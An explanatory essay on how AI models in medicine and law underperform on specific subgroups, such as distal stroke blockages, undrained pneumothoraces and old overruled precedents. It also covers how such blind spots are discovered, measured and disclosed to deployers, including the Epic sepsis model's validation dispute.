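# Telling Deployers What an AI Model Cannot Distinguish: Blind Spots in Medicine and Law

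## What a blind spot is and who needs to be told

CINA LVO is a commercial AI program that looks for blocked large arteries in the brain scans of people with a suspected stroke. *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* covers 400 patients, who had 221 such blockages in total. The program caught 87% of those in the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery (M1), 13% of those in the near part of the next stretch (M2), and none further along M2 or in the arteries at the back of the brain. The manual excludes the back of the brain from the program's intended use but includes M2.

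Hospitals, law firms and other organisations now use AI models they did not build, and they rely on others for much of what they know about a model's weak points. Average scores are little help in finding them. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, an earlier test of CINA LVO, reported that the program caught 153 of 156 blockages in brain arteries, or 98.1%. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (Susanti, Cuandra and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of CINA LVO and three rival programs and found a detection rate of 87%. For blockages in the M2 segment, which is further along the artery, the rates in those studies range from 13% to 86%. The best result came from a rival program, so the weakness probably belongs to particular models more than to the task. Only one of the studies looked at the back of the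 brain. People with blockages further along the artery may still benefit from having the clot removed, as *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* points out, but automated triage is less likely to identify them.

### The definition

A blind spot is a group of cases, united by a concept people can name, on which a model does much worse than on the rest. The formal version comes from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Take a classifier *f*, a set *D* of labelled images, and some measure of performance *p*. A coherent subset Ψ of *D* is a blind spot if

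p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ)

that is, if performance inside Ψ is far below performance on everything in *D* outside it. For the stroke program, Ψ could be the scans with an M2 blockage and *p* the share of blockages caught. The definition carries over to text if court opinions take the place of images.

A blind spot has to be a coherent category, because anyone can group an imperfect model's mistakes into a set on which its accuracy is zero. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. Someone who looks only at the other 10% could conclude that the model always fails on such pictures. A blind spot therefore has to include the successes in the category along with the failures. It also needs a description that a person can apply to the next case, as a doctor could with "blockages in M2" but not with a list of scan numbers.

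The sign ≪ has no fixed numerical threshold. Which measure to use, and how large a gap on it counts as "much worse", are judgements that depend on the consequences of a mistake.

### The measures, and what an average hides

A mammography study gives real counts for the measures that recur in this field. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) ran a program called Transpara on the mammograms of 15,356 women in Germany, which two radiologists also read as usual. The program gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and a score of 10 counted as a flag.

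| | Cancer found | No cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 102 | 1,121 | 1,223 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 14,120 | 14,133 |
| Total | 115 | 15,241 | 15,356 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches, here 102 of 115, or 88.7%. The 115 are the cancers that either the radiologists or the software detected, so the table leaves out any that they all missed. Positive predictive value is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, here 102 of 1,223, or 8.3%. This value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If cancer had been ten times as common among these women and the software had otherwise performed the same, about half the alarms would have been correct. A hospital with a different mix of patients should expect a different figure from the brochure's.

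AUC is the probability that a model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a cut-off between flagged and not flagged. Transpara's AUC was 0.94, which means it ranks cases well, but AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms a radiologist will have to look at.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the easiest measure to misread. Transpara's accuracy on these counts is 92.6%, but a program that never flagged anyone would have scored 99.3%.

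All four measures are averages over whatever cases are in the test, so a small category has little effect on them. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the cases in a group that makes up 95% of the total, and on 40% of the remaining 5%. Out of 10,000 cases, it gets 9,025 right in the large group and 200 in the small one, which is 92.25% overall. Its accuracy is 55 percentage points lower in the small group, but this lowers the overall figure by less than three points. If the model failed on every case in the small group, it would still score 90.25%.

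Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, show the same thing in law. They gave language models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that overruled an earlier decision, meaning that the court declared it no longer binding, and asked the models to identify that decision. Overall, the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 got 71% of 236 right, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73%. But GPT-5 was right on 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before that, while Gemini went only from 75% to 72% to 65%. The oldest group has just 17 cases, of which GPT-5 got 6 right and Gemini 11, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A firm whose case depends on nineteenth-century precedent would still want to see the results by period.

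Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, observe that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones. A model can therefore do badly on the dangerous cases and still score well overall, because the common cases dominate the score. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, recommend measuring each subgroup separately, provided each is large enough to give a meaningful result. That condition is hard to meet. In the German study, Transpara caught 8 of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, and 53 of the 59 cancers of a slower-growing type. This may be a blind spot, but with only 12 cases the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%, and the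 average radiologist's 10 out of 12 is not clearly better. Lehnen and colleagues nevertheless took the result as a reason to keep human readers.

### How a model comes to lack a distinction

Sometimes a blind spot arises because nobody labelled the category. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give the example of a "lung cancer" label that covers solid and partly solid tumours, and tumours at the centre and at the edge of the lung. A model that learns from that label alone gets no signal that these differ, and a test that uses the same label cannot show whether the model handles one of them worse. In law, a widely used collection of European Court of Human Rights cases labels every case either "violation" or "non-violation". Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that about 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases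 were inadmissible, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline or had not first gone through the national courts. The court never considers the merits of such a complaint. Lawyers treat this as very different from losing on the merits, but a model that learns from these labels cannot express the difference.

A model can perform well on a group that has no label of its own. On limb X-rays marked only "normal" or "abnormal", Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, and 0.98 for images that showed metal hardware. Neither group had its own label, but only the joint disease was a blind spot.

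In other cases the model has the category but confuses it with a similar one. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* describes software that detected something on the image but mislabelled it, for instance calling an opacity (a hazy patch) a mass or a nodule. Of the 38 images on which it missed an opacity, it still marked 25 as abnormal. Such an error does little harm if a radiologist looks at every image marked abnormal, but more if the label decides who gets a follow-up scan.

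Lawyers face a similar problem when they check whether a precedent is still good law. A later court may have overruled it, criticised it, or merely "distinguished" it, which means finding that it does not apply to the new facts. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, asked language models from 2025 to sort 239 such citations. GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed list of labels. It was right 67.7% of the time, largely because it did well on "distinguished", by far the most common label. It recognised 4 of the 36 instances of "criticized" and none of the 9 instances of "questioned". Some of these errors are harmless, since lawyers disagree about where criticism ends and questioning begins, and almost a fifth of the citations had more than one acceptable label. Mistakes about invalidated precedents are harder to excuse. When Demir and Canbaz merged the labels into five broad groups,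 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time but put 9 of the 30 invalidated precedents in milder groups.

A failure is hardest to notice when a model tracks a proxy, something that usually accompanies the category it is meant to detect. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples. Models that predict from a microscope image whether a tumour has a BRAF gene mutation may instead be detecting microsatellite instability, which often occurs with it. When the researchers tested models within a single subgroup, such as only tumours with that instability, accuracy fell substantially. The blind spot covers cases that have the proxy or the category but not both, and a test set with few such cases will not reveal it.

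The human rights cases also have proxies, which help predict the outcome but have no bearing on whether a state violated someone's rights. In inadmissible cases, the statement of facts almost always opens with a stock sentence on the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In other cases, that sentence is in a section the dataset leaves out, so the word "represented" strongly predicts the outcome. The length of the text and the country the complaint is against are also strong predictors.

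### Who can do what about it

The same information about a model differs in value to its developer, deployer and end user. The developer builds the model or the product based on it. The deployer, such as a hospital or a law firm, puts it to use. The end user, such as a nurse, a radiologist or a lawyer, acts on the output.

Only the developer can repair the model. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists several training methods that raise performance on the worst-off group, but these methods generally require knowing, or being able to approximate, the groups in advance. Santosh and colleagues instead gave an expert on the court a list of predictive words, had the expert pick out the legally irrelevant ones, and trained the model not to rely on them. Afterwards, what the model relied on was closer to what experts consider relevant. A developer that cannot or will not repair a gap can still narrow the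 stated intended use to exclude it, as the maker of CINA LVO did for the back of the brain.

A deployer can decline to buy the system, buy a competitor's product, restrict the system to the cases it handles well, or send some cases to a person. Susanti and colleagues advise that a radiologist or neurologist review the scans in which stroke software finds nothing, because the software is least dependable when its result is negative. A deployer often cannot remove the problem by adjusting the system's settings. In the eye clinic workflow described in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, a more cautious setting recovered part of the lost sensitivity for diabetic eye disease and required a little extra reviewing. For age-related macular degeneration, it recovered little sensitivity and required much more reviewing.

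The end user can override an individual output, so they have good reason to want to know when to do it. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports on 920 slide readings that pathologists made with AI help. The pathologists missed a diagnosis in 35 readings, and the model was also wrong in 19 of those. The 19 errors came from only six cases. In four of the six, pathologists recognised the cancer when they read without the model, so they had the skill to overrule it, and a warning about that type of slide might have prompted them to do so.

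But people can override the software only in cases they see. In the eye clinic workflow, no ophthalmologist looks at an image that the software has passed as healthy, so telling ophthalmologists about the blind spot would not help. Whoever designs the workflow needs to know about it.

### Gaps nobody has found

A developer can disclose only the blind spots it knows about, and there is no way to be sure that all of them have been found. Plumb and colleagues note that no one can realistically list every coherent subset of a real dataset to check it. They had to train models on artificial pictures of simple shapes to study ones whose blind spots they knew completely.

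The usual practice is to split test results by whatever the records contain, such as age, sex or type of scanner. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects that this cannot expose failures caused by properties of the image that clinical logs don't record. *Beyond Metadata* similarly argues that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the data developers have.

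So if a manual has no warning about a subgroup, the developer may have tested that subgroup and found nothing wrong, or may never have tested it. A hospital could tell which only if the documentation listed the tested subgroups and the number of cases in each. "8 of 12 triple-negative cancers" is weak evidence, but a radiologist can see from it that there may be a problem and how little anyone yet knows about it.

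## Image classifiers that fail on subtypes of disease

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model for reading chest X-rays was much better at detecting pneumothorax in patients who already had the drain. They called the general problem hidden stratification, in which a dataset contains unlabelled subgroups that can affect how well a model performs.

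### The chest drain

The X-rays came from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest images from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. The model was a neural network that another researcher had trained to reproduce a published system. Its AUC for pneumothorax closely matched the published figure of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. To check this, a radiologist labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set as drained or undrained. The AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

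The model ranks a pneumothorax without a chest drain below an X-ray with no pneumothorax almost a quarter of the time, compared with about 6% of the time for a pneumothorax with a drain. Positive predictive value was also higher with a drain (0.90) than without one (0.60), though some of that difference may be because pneumothorax is more common among patients who have drains.

In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected the patients who needed the model least. A pneumothorax with a drain has already been found and is usually benign, while an untreated one can be life-threatening.

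The drain misled the model because it is an easy proxy for the disease. Training adjusts a network until its scores match the labels, and the network can use any visible feature that helps. A drain is easy to see, while the collapsed lung may show only as a thin line, so a network that learns to detect the drain gets most of the positive examples right.

The drained collapses may also have been larger and easier to see, but that probably doesn't fully explain the results. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained new networks on CXR14 and on CheXpert, another public collection. The networks gave higher scores to X-rays with a drain even among patients who had no pneumothorax, which the size of a collapse can't explain.

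The 80% figure is less certain. In the CXR14 cases that Olesen and colleagues used, 49.5% of the men with a pneumothorax and 42.8% of the women had a drain. Some of the labels came from non-experts, and they urge caution partly because the studies disagree. If the lower figures are right, the overall score overstates the model's performance on undrained cases by somewhat less than it seemed to, but the model still does worse on those cases.

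The drains also seem to explain why earlier researchers had found that pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. One team had suspected breast shadows, but tested the idea and rejected it. Olesen and colleagues noticed that drains were not equally common in the two sexes. The gap in AUC was statistically significant on the original CheXpert test images, but not after they made drains equally common in men and women. A manual that reported results by sex alone would therefore have disclosed a real difference but misled a hospital about which patients were at risk.

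### Fractures, joints and dolphins

The hip fracture data in the same study came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.994, which is close to perfect. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test set by location and by how far the bone had moved out of place.

| Fracture | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 99.7% |
| Subcapital | 169 | 98.7% |
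| Cervical | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 95.7% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 100% |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 98.3% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

The first four types are locations near the top of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures, which cross the bone's neck, made up 13% of the cases but about seven of the roughly twelve that the model missed. The model also missed about one in ten subtle fractures, compared with one in fifty fractures overall. Both differences are statistically significant but much milder than the drain problem. Because the test included only 38 subtle fractures, the model's true sensitivity to them could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 96%. A hospital might still want to know about this weakness, since tired doctors presumably overlook subtle fractures too.

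Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four reasons why a model may do badly on a subgroup: the subgroup is rare, its labels are often wrong, its visible signs are subtle, or it lacks some misleading feature that the model relies on. The limb X-rays described earlier, where the model did worst on degenerative joint disease, are an example of wrong labels. A radiologist re-read the images and found that the original labels had marked 92% of those with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. The condition wasn't rare, since it appeared in 43% of the abnormal images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave findings they consider unimportant out of their reports, so the labels omit them too. Because radiologists seem to consider the condition unimportant, the researchers doubt that this particular failure matters much to patients.

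Researchers can rarely test these causes one at a time in medical images, so the 2020 version of the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs. It has 20 broad classes, such as marine mammals, each with five narrower ones, such as dolphins. A network trained only on the broad classes was sometimes more than 30 percentage points less accurate on one narrow class than on the broad class containing it. When the researchers shuffled the narrow labels at random, the variation in accuracy between them fell by 66% on average, so chance doesn't explain such gaps.

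They then removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. When they instead corrupted a quarter of the dolphins' labels, accuracy fell to 73% on dolphins and by two points on all marine mammals. Each change lowered accuracy on mountains more, from 90% to about 72%.

### Three ways of looking

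One way to find such subgroups is to list them in advance and label the test images accordingly, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. The hip fracture table is an example. Only the test set needs the extra labels, and a professional body could set a standard list so that results from different products are comparable. But the method can't find a subgroup that nobody thought to list. A list of types of pneumothorax might easily have covered size, side and cause but left out treatment. Lists also go out of date when new treatments leave new marks on images.

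Even a good list of subgroups needs careful analysis, because subgroups overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* looked at networks that classify small regions of mammograms as normal or abnormal. The networks were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Race and density had no significant association with missed abnormalities. A hospital that checked one characteristic at a time could have blamed the wrong one. Subgroup labels also don't help a deployer if the developer doesn't report results for those subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention a dataset with labels for more than 2,000 diagnoses, but the published results covered only the top-level categories.

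In error auditing, the method that revealed the drain problem, an expert looks through the cases a model got wrong and asks what they have in common. Nobody has to guess the subgroup beforehand, and only suspicious subgroups need labels. But the expert has to notice the pattern. Suppose a subtype makes up 2% of true cases, and the model detects 60% of those and 90% of the rest. Only seven or eight of every 100 missed cases will belong to the subtype. An expert might well see nothing unusual, especially if the subtype has no striking visual sign. Oakden-Rayner (2022) still pursued error auditing in a doctoral thesis that includes a paper on the "medical algorithmic audit" and an audit of a hip fracture system.

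The remaining option is to have a computer search for the subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, k-means clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups of similar items. They applied it to the positive cases in each test set and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. It worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It didn't work for the limb X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other, and joint disease in 12% and 8%. A person comparing those groups would have had little chance of noticing that either feature mattered. Clustering can separate subgroups only if they are already separated in the network's internal description of the images.

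### How automated discovery works

Later methods follow the same basic plan with more refinement. Papers call them slice discovery or blind spot discovery methods.

The method first turns each test image into a vector (a list of numbers). These numbers are usually the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer, on which it bases its final answer, so images that the classifier treats alike get similar vectors. Some versions take the vectors from a different network, such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Many then compress the vectors, because shorter vectors are easier to group.

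Next, a clustering algorithm looks for images that are close together and that the classifier often gets wrong. PlaneSpot, a method from Plumb and colleagues, describes each image by three numbers:

(s₁, s₂, w · h)

s₁ and s₂ are the components of the compressed vector, h is the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and w sets how much that confidence counts. Two images fall into the same group if the classifier represents them similarly and has about the same confidence in the correct class for both. PlaneSpot then ranks the groups by their error rate times their number of errors. A group of 50 images with 30 errors scores 0.6 × 30 = 18, and a group of 400 with 60 errors scores 9. A group of 10 images with 8 errors scores only 6.4, so a rare subtype can rank low even if the classifier nearly always fails on it.

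Finally, a person looks at the top groups and tries to say what the images in each have in common. The computer does not label the groups, so someone has to supply a description, such as "undrained", before there is anything to put in a manual.

Olesen and colleagues used a method of this kind on chest X-rays. It ranks groups by the squared difference between the model's score and the truth, so it needs no cut-off for what counts as an error. It recovered the drain problem and led to an apparently new one in models that detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. After looking at the groups where the model did best and worst, the researchers suspected that heart-monitor cables played a part, and labelled 100 images from each group to check. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images in the worst group and 10% in the best. Among patients with it, they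 appeared in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. One would expect this pattern if the model treats cables as a sign of disease. With this method, nobody had to label cables in the whole collection. But the researchers were not radiologists, and they point out that drains and cables are visible to the human eye, which may not be true of other features that mislead a model.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* raises a more basic objection, that clustering a network's vectors can't reveal a difference the vectors no longer record. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a machine took the image, but that variation can still make the network's answers worse.

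### Tests on planted blind spots

To measure how much these methods miss, Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots in networks trained to detect squares in the artificial pictures of shapes mentioned earlier. They mislabeled every training picture that had a particular combination of features, so the network learned to fail on that combination. They made 100 such set-ups, each with one to three blind spots, and confirmed that the networks were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

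Each discovery method could return up to ten groups of images. A group counted as part of a blind spot if at least 80% of its images came from that blind spot, and a blind spot counted as found if such groups together covered at least 80% of it. The researchers then repeated the test with real photographs. In one example, the task was to detect an animal, and the planted blind spots were "zebras" and "elephants with people". They lowered both thresholds to 50% because this test was harder.

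| Method | Blind spots found, artificial pictures | False groups, artificial pictures | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

On photographs, the best method missed about half of the planted blind spots, even by the easier standard. The table has no column for false groups on photographs, because a group that matches no planted blind spot might be a natural blind spot. The low rates of false groups on artificial pictures exclude set-ups in which a method found nothing.

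All the methods did worse when a model had more blind spots, and a large part of the failures came from merging several blind spots into one group. Most also did worse on more narrowly defined blind spots. Both findings are a concern in medicine, where a model may well have several blind spots and the important ones can be as narrow as "cervical fractures with little displacement".

The planted failures were also nearly total, at least in the artificial pictures. Natural blind spots are often partial, like the drop from 98% to 90% for subtle hip fractures, and I expect those to be harder to find. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted blind spots resemble natural ones. They also warn that repairing one blind spot can make another worse, which is especially dangerous for a developer who has found only half of them.

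### Whether people can name the groups

A correct group is useful only if someone describes it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who had taken a graduate course or worked in machine learning or a related field. The students stood in for developers looking for failures, not for the end users whom developers warn about those failures.

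The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and this time nobody had planted any failures. The researchers chose aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four groups of images from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline that picked misclassified images at random, making 60 groups in total. Each student saw 12 groups, 20 images at a time, without knowing where each group came from. For each group, the student described where the model does badly and marked the images that fitted the description. Three students saw each group, which produced 180 descriptions.

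The researchers then checked the descriptions against other images. If a student wrote that the model fails on "broccoli on pizza", they looked for up to 40 photographs of broccoli on pizza and measured how often the model detected the broccoli. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on broccoli in general. They found fewer than 15 suitable images for 44 of the 180 descriptions, so the results cover the other 136.

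Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. PlaneSpot came second here even though it had found the most planted blind spots. The study was too small to show that Domino is better than PlaneSpot, but a method's success at finding planted blind spots doesn't guarantee that people will draw the right conclusions from its groups.

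The students could not judge whether a description was correct by how many images it matched. Groups from the two discovery methods looked more coherent than the random mistakes, with the student's description matching about 13 of the 20 images on average, against 9. But 60% of the descriptions that matched at least 15 images were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods look for errors, so they may return the failures from a category and leave out its successes, as in the example of the zebras with people.

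The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. Specialists reading X-rays would know better what to look for, but the features would also be harder to see than an everyday object such as a pizza. The remedy in either case is to collect new cases that fit the description and measure the model on them, as the researchers did, before telling anyone about a blind spot.

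### Language models and features inside the network

Several recent methods use a language model for the naming step. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose what the failing images have in common, using the classifier's internal activations as evidence. An earlier version, *LADDER* (2024), uses a language model because clustering produces incoherent groups and a fixed list of attributes leaves some errors out. The method has been tested on chest X-rays and mammograms.

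Other work of this kind addresses general computer vision and has not yet reached medicine. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) generates readable attributes for a given task and searches for combinations on which a model does badly. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose situations in which the model being tested might fail, finds matching examples with a second model that handles both images and text, and then tests statistically whether errors are more common there. This automates the checking that Johnson and colleagues had to do by hand.

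*DISCERN* (Menon, 2024) found that people understood a text classifier's systematic errors over 25% better, in relative terms, from a description in words than from a cluster of examples. This is encouraging for legal tools, though the experiment used ordinary text classification datasets.

*Beyond Metadata* takes a different route and decides on the names first. Its objection to unnamed clusters is that they can show that a model's performance varies without telling a clinician what failed or why. The method, CAPRA, trains small models to estimate properties such as the patient's age band or the sharpness of the picture from the image itself. It corrects these estimates on a small set of images for which the true properties are known. It can then look for the worst subgroup even where a hospital's records lack the information:

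R_worst = max E[loss | Zₖ = v], over all k and v with P(Zₖ = v) ≥ π_min

Here Zₖ is the estimated value of property k, such as sharpness, and v is one of its possible values, such as "blurred". The formula calculates the average loss, a measure of error, for each value of each property and returns the highest. In tests on eye photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays, CAPRA revealed differences in performance that were not visible in the recorded data. When the researchers used its subgroups to retrain models with five existing methods, accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup rose with all five methods on the eye photographs and with four on the chest X-rays.

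CAPRA amounts to an automated form of labelling in advance, so it shares that method's main limitation and can't find a failure along a property that nobody put on the list. The condition at the end of the formula also excludes any subgroup whose share of the images is below a minimum, π_min, because estimates for tiny groups are unreliable. This could exclude a rare and dangerous subtype.

Researchers have also begun to use the features inside medical networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a vector from the first as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that ten such features could preserve up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks, and that a language model could give features specific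 names. Named features would be a natural way to describe blind spots, though the study wasn't looking for them.

*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) does use such features to detect failures, in a network that outlines tumours. A separate classifier predicts from the active features whether the outline is wrong. It worked best with features from the network's deeper layers and with a fairly small set of 1,536, of which eight were active at a time. The procedure handles more than five images a second, so a hospital could in principle run it on every scan and send doubtful ones to a radiologist. However, a warning about a single scan does not identify a blind spot, and it comes too late to help a hospital decide whether to buy the system.

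### How many cases it takes

Whichever way a subgroup comes to light, someone has to measure performance on it, and for rare subtypes this is often the hardest part. Homeyer and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how precise an estimate needs to be and working out the number of cases from that. For a sensitivity p, and a margin of error d either way at the usual 95% confidence level, the approximate number of true cases is

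n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Suppose a model's sensitivity for some subtype is near 60%, and a hospital wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. The hospital needs n = 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01, or about 92 cases of that subtype. If the subtype makes up 2% of all positives, a test set of unselected cases needs about 92 / 0.02 = 4,600 positives to include that many.

The German mammography study found 115 cancers among 15,356 women. At that rate, finding 4,600 cancers would require more than 600,000 women, and would give the model's detection rate for the subtype only to within 10 points. An estimate of 60%, give or take 10 points, is enough to tell the subtype apart from one the model catches 90% of the time, but not from one it catches 68% of the time. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take four times as many women.

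Searching through many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 100 subgroups on which the model does equally well, about five will look significantly different by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The smallest subgroups will tend to show the most extreme results. So developers need to remeasure any subgroup they find this way on new cases, which may double the number of cases required.

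Peeters, Rommes and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening*, did such a calculation for MONA.health's commercial program for detecting diabetic eye disease. They wanted to know whether the program met a minimum standard in each subgroup of 75% sensitivity and 78% specificity, the share of healthy people whom the program correctly passes. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of the size they had chosen, they needed 338 people with the disease and 203 without it in every subgroup. They advise caution about results from any smaller subgroup.

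Their test set had 16,772 patient visits, almost half of which involved disease serious enough for referral, but a subgroup with less than about 4% of the diseased patients would still have fallen short of 338. Among the subgroups they reported, sensitivity was 82.5% for people over 65 and 84.0% for white patients, compared with 90.7% overall. Peeters and colleagues conclude that performance was stable and did not deteriorate significantly in any subgroup, and all these figures exceed the 75% minimum. But the program missed 17.5% of the diseased patients over 65, compared with 9.3% of diseased patients overall, and a clinic with mostly elderly patients would have reason to care about that difference.

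A developer doesn't need thousands of positives if it collects cases of the subtype deliberately, for example by asking several hospitals for their last 92. This gives a sound estimate for the subtype as long as the hospitals don't select the clearest images. It is probably the only practical approach for rare diseases, but it requires somebody to have thought of the subtype already.

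## A hospital sepsis alert and what its documentation left out

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, so many hospitals use software to warn staff when a patient may have it. One of the most common such programs in the United States is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. The blind spot in its first version was patients whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis, for whom a warning would be most useful.

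### What hospitals were told

Epic built the first version on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model takes its inputs from the patient's record. They include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders, and the lines and drains attached to the patient. It is a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

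p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is an input, such as the patient's temperature or whether someone has ordered a certain drug, and each b is a weight learned from past patients. Staff see p as a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates throughout the stay. The hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

Epic describes each of its models to customers in a model brief. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compares the brief to a drug's package insert. A hospital could learn from the sepsis brief what the model was for, which inputs it used and how Epic had tested it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hundreds of hospitals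 were using the model in March 2021, but Epic had not updated the brief since December 2016, according to *Supplementary Online Content* (Lu, Callahan and Patel, 2022).

### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 stays at their own hospital, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

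The researchers also counted the patients flagged by the model whose sepsis clinicians had not treated promptly, defined as no antibiotics by three hours after onset. There were 183, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also counted the 183 patients as a benefit of the model, since staff might otherwise have missed them, and said that customers have "complete transparency" into the model.

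The threshold argument is partly right, because a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms. But the model already missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at a threshold of 6, and it would have missed more at a higher one. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and 6 was within Epic's recommended range.

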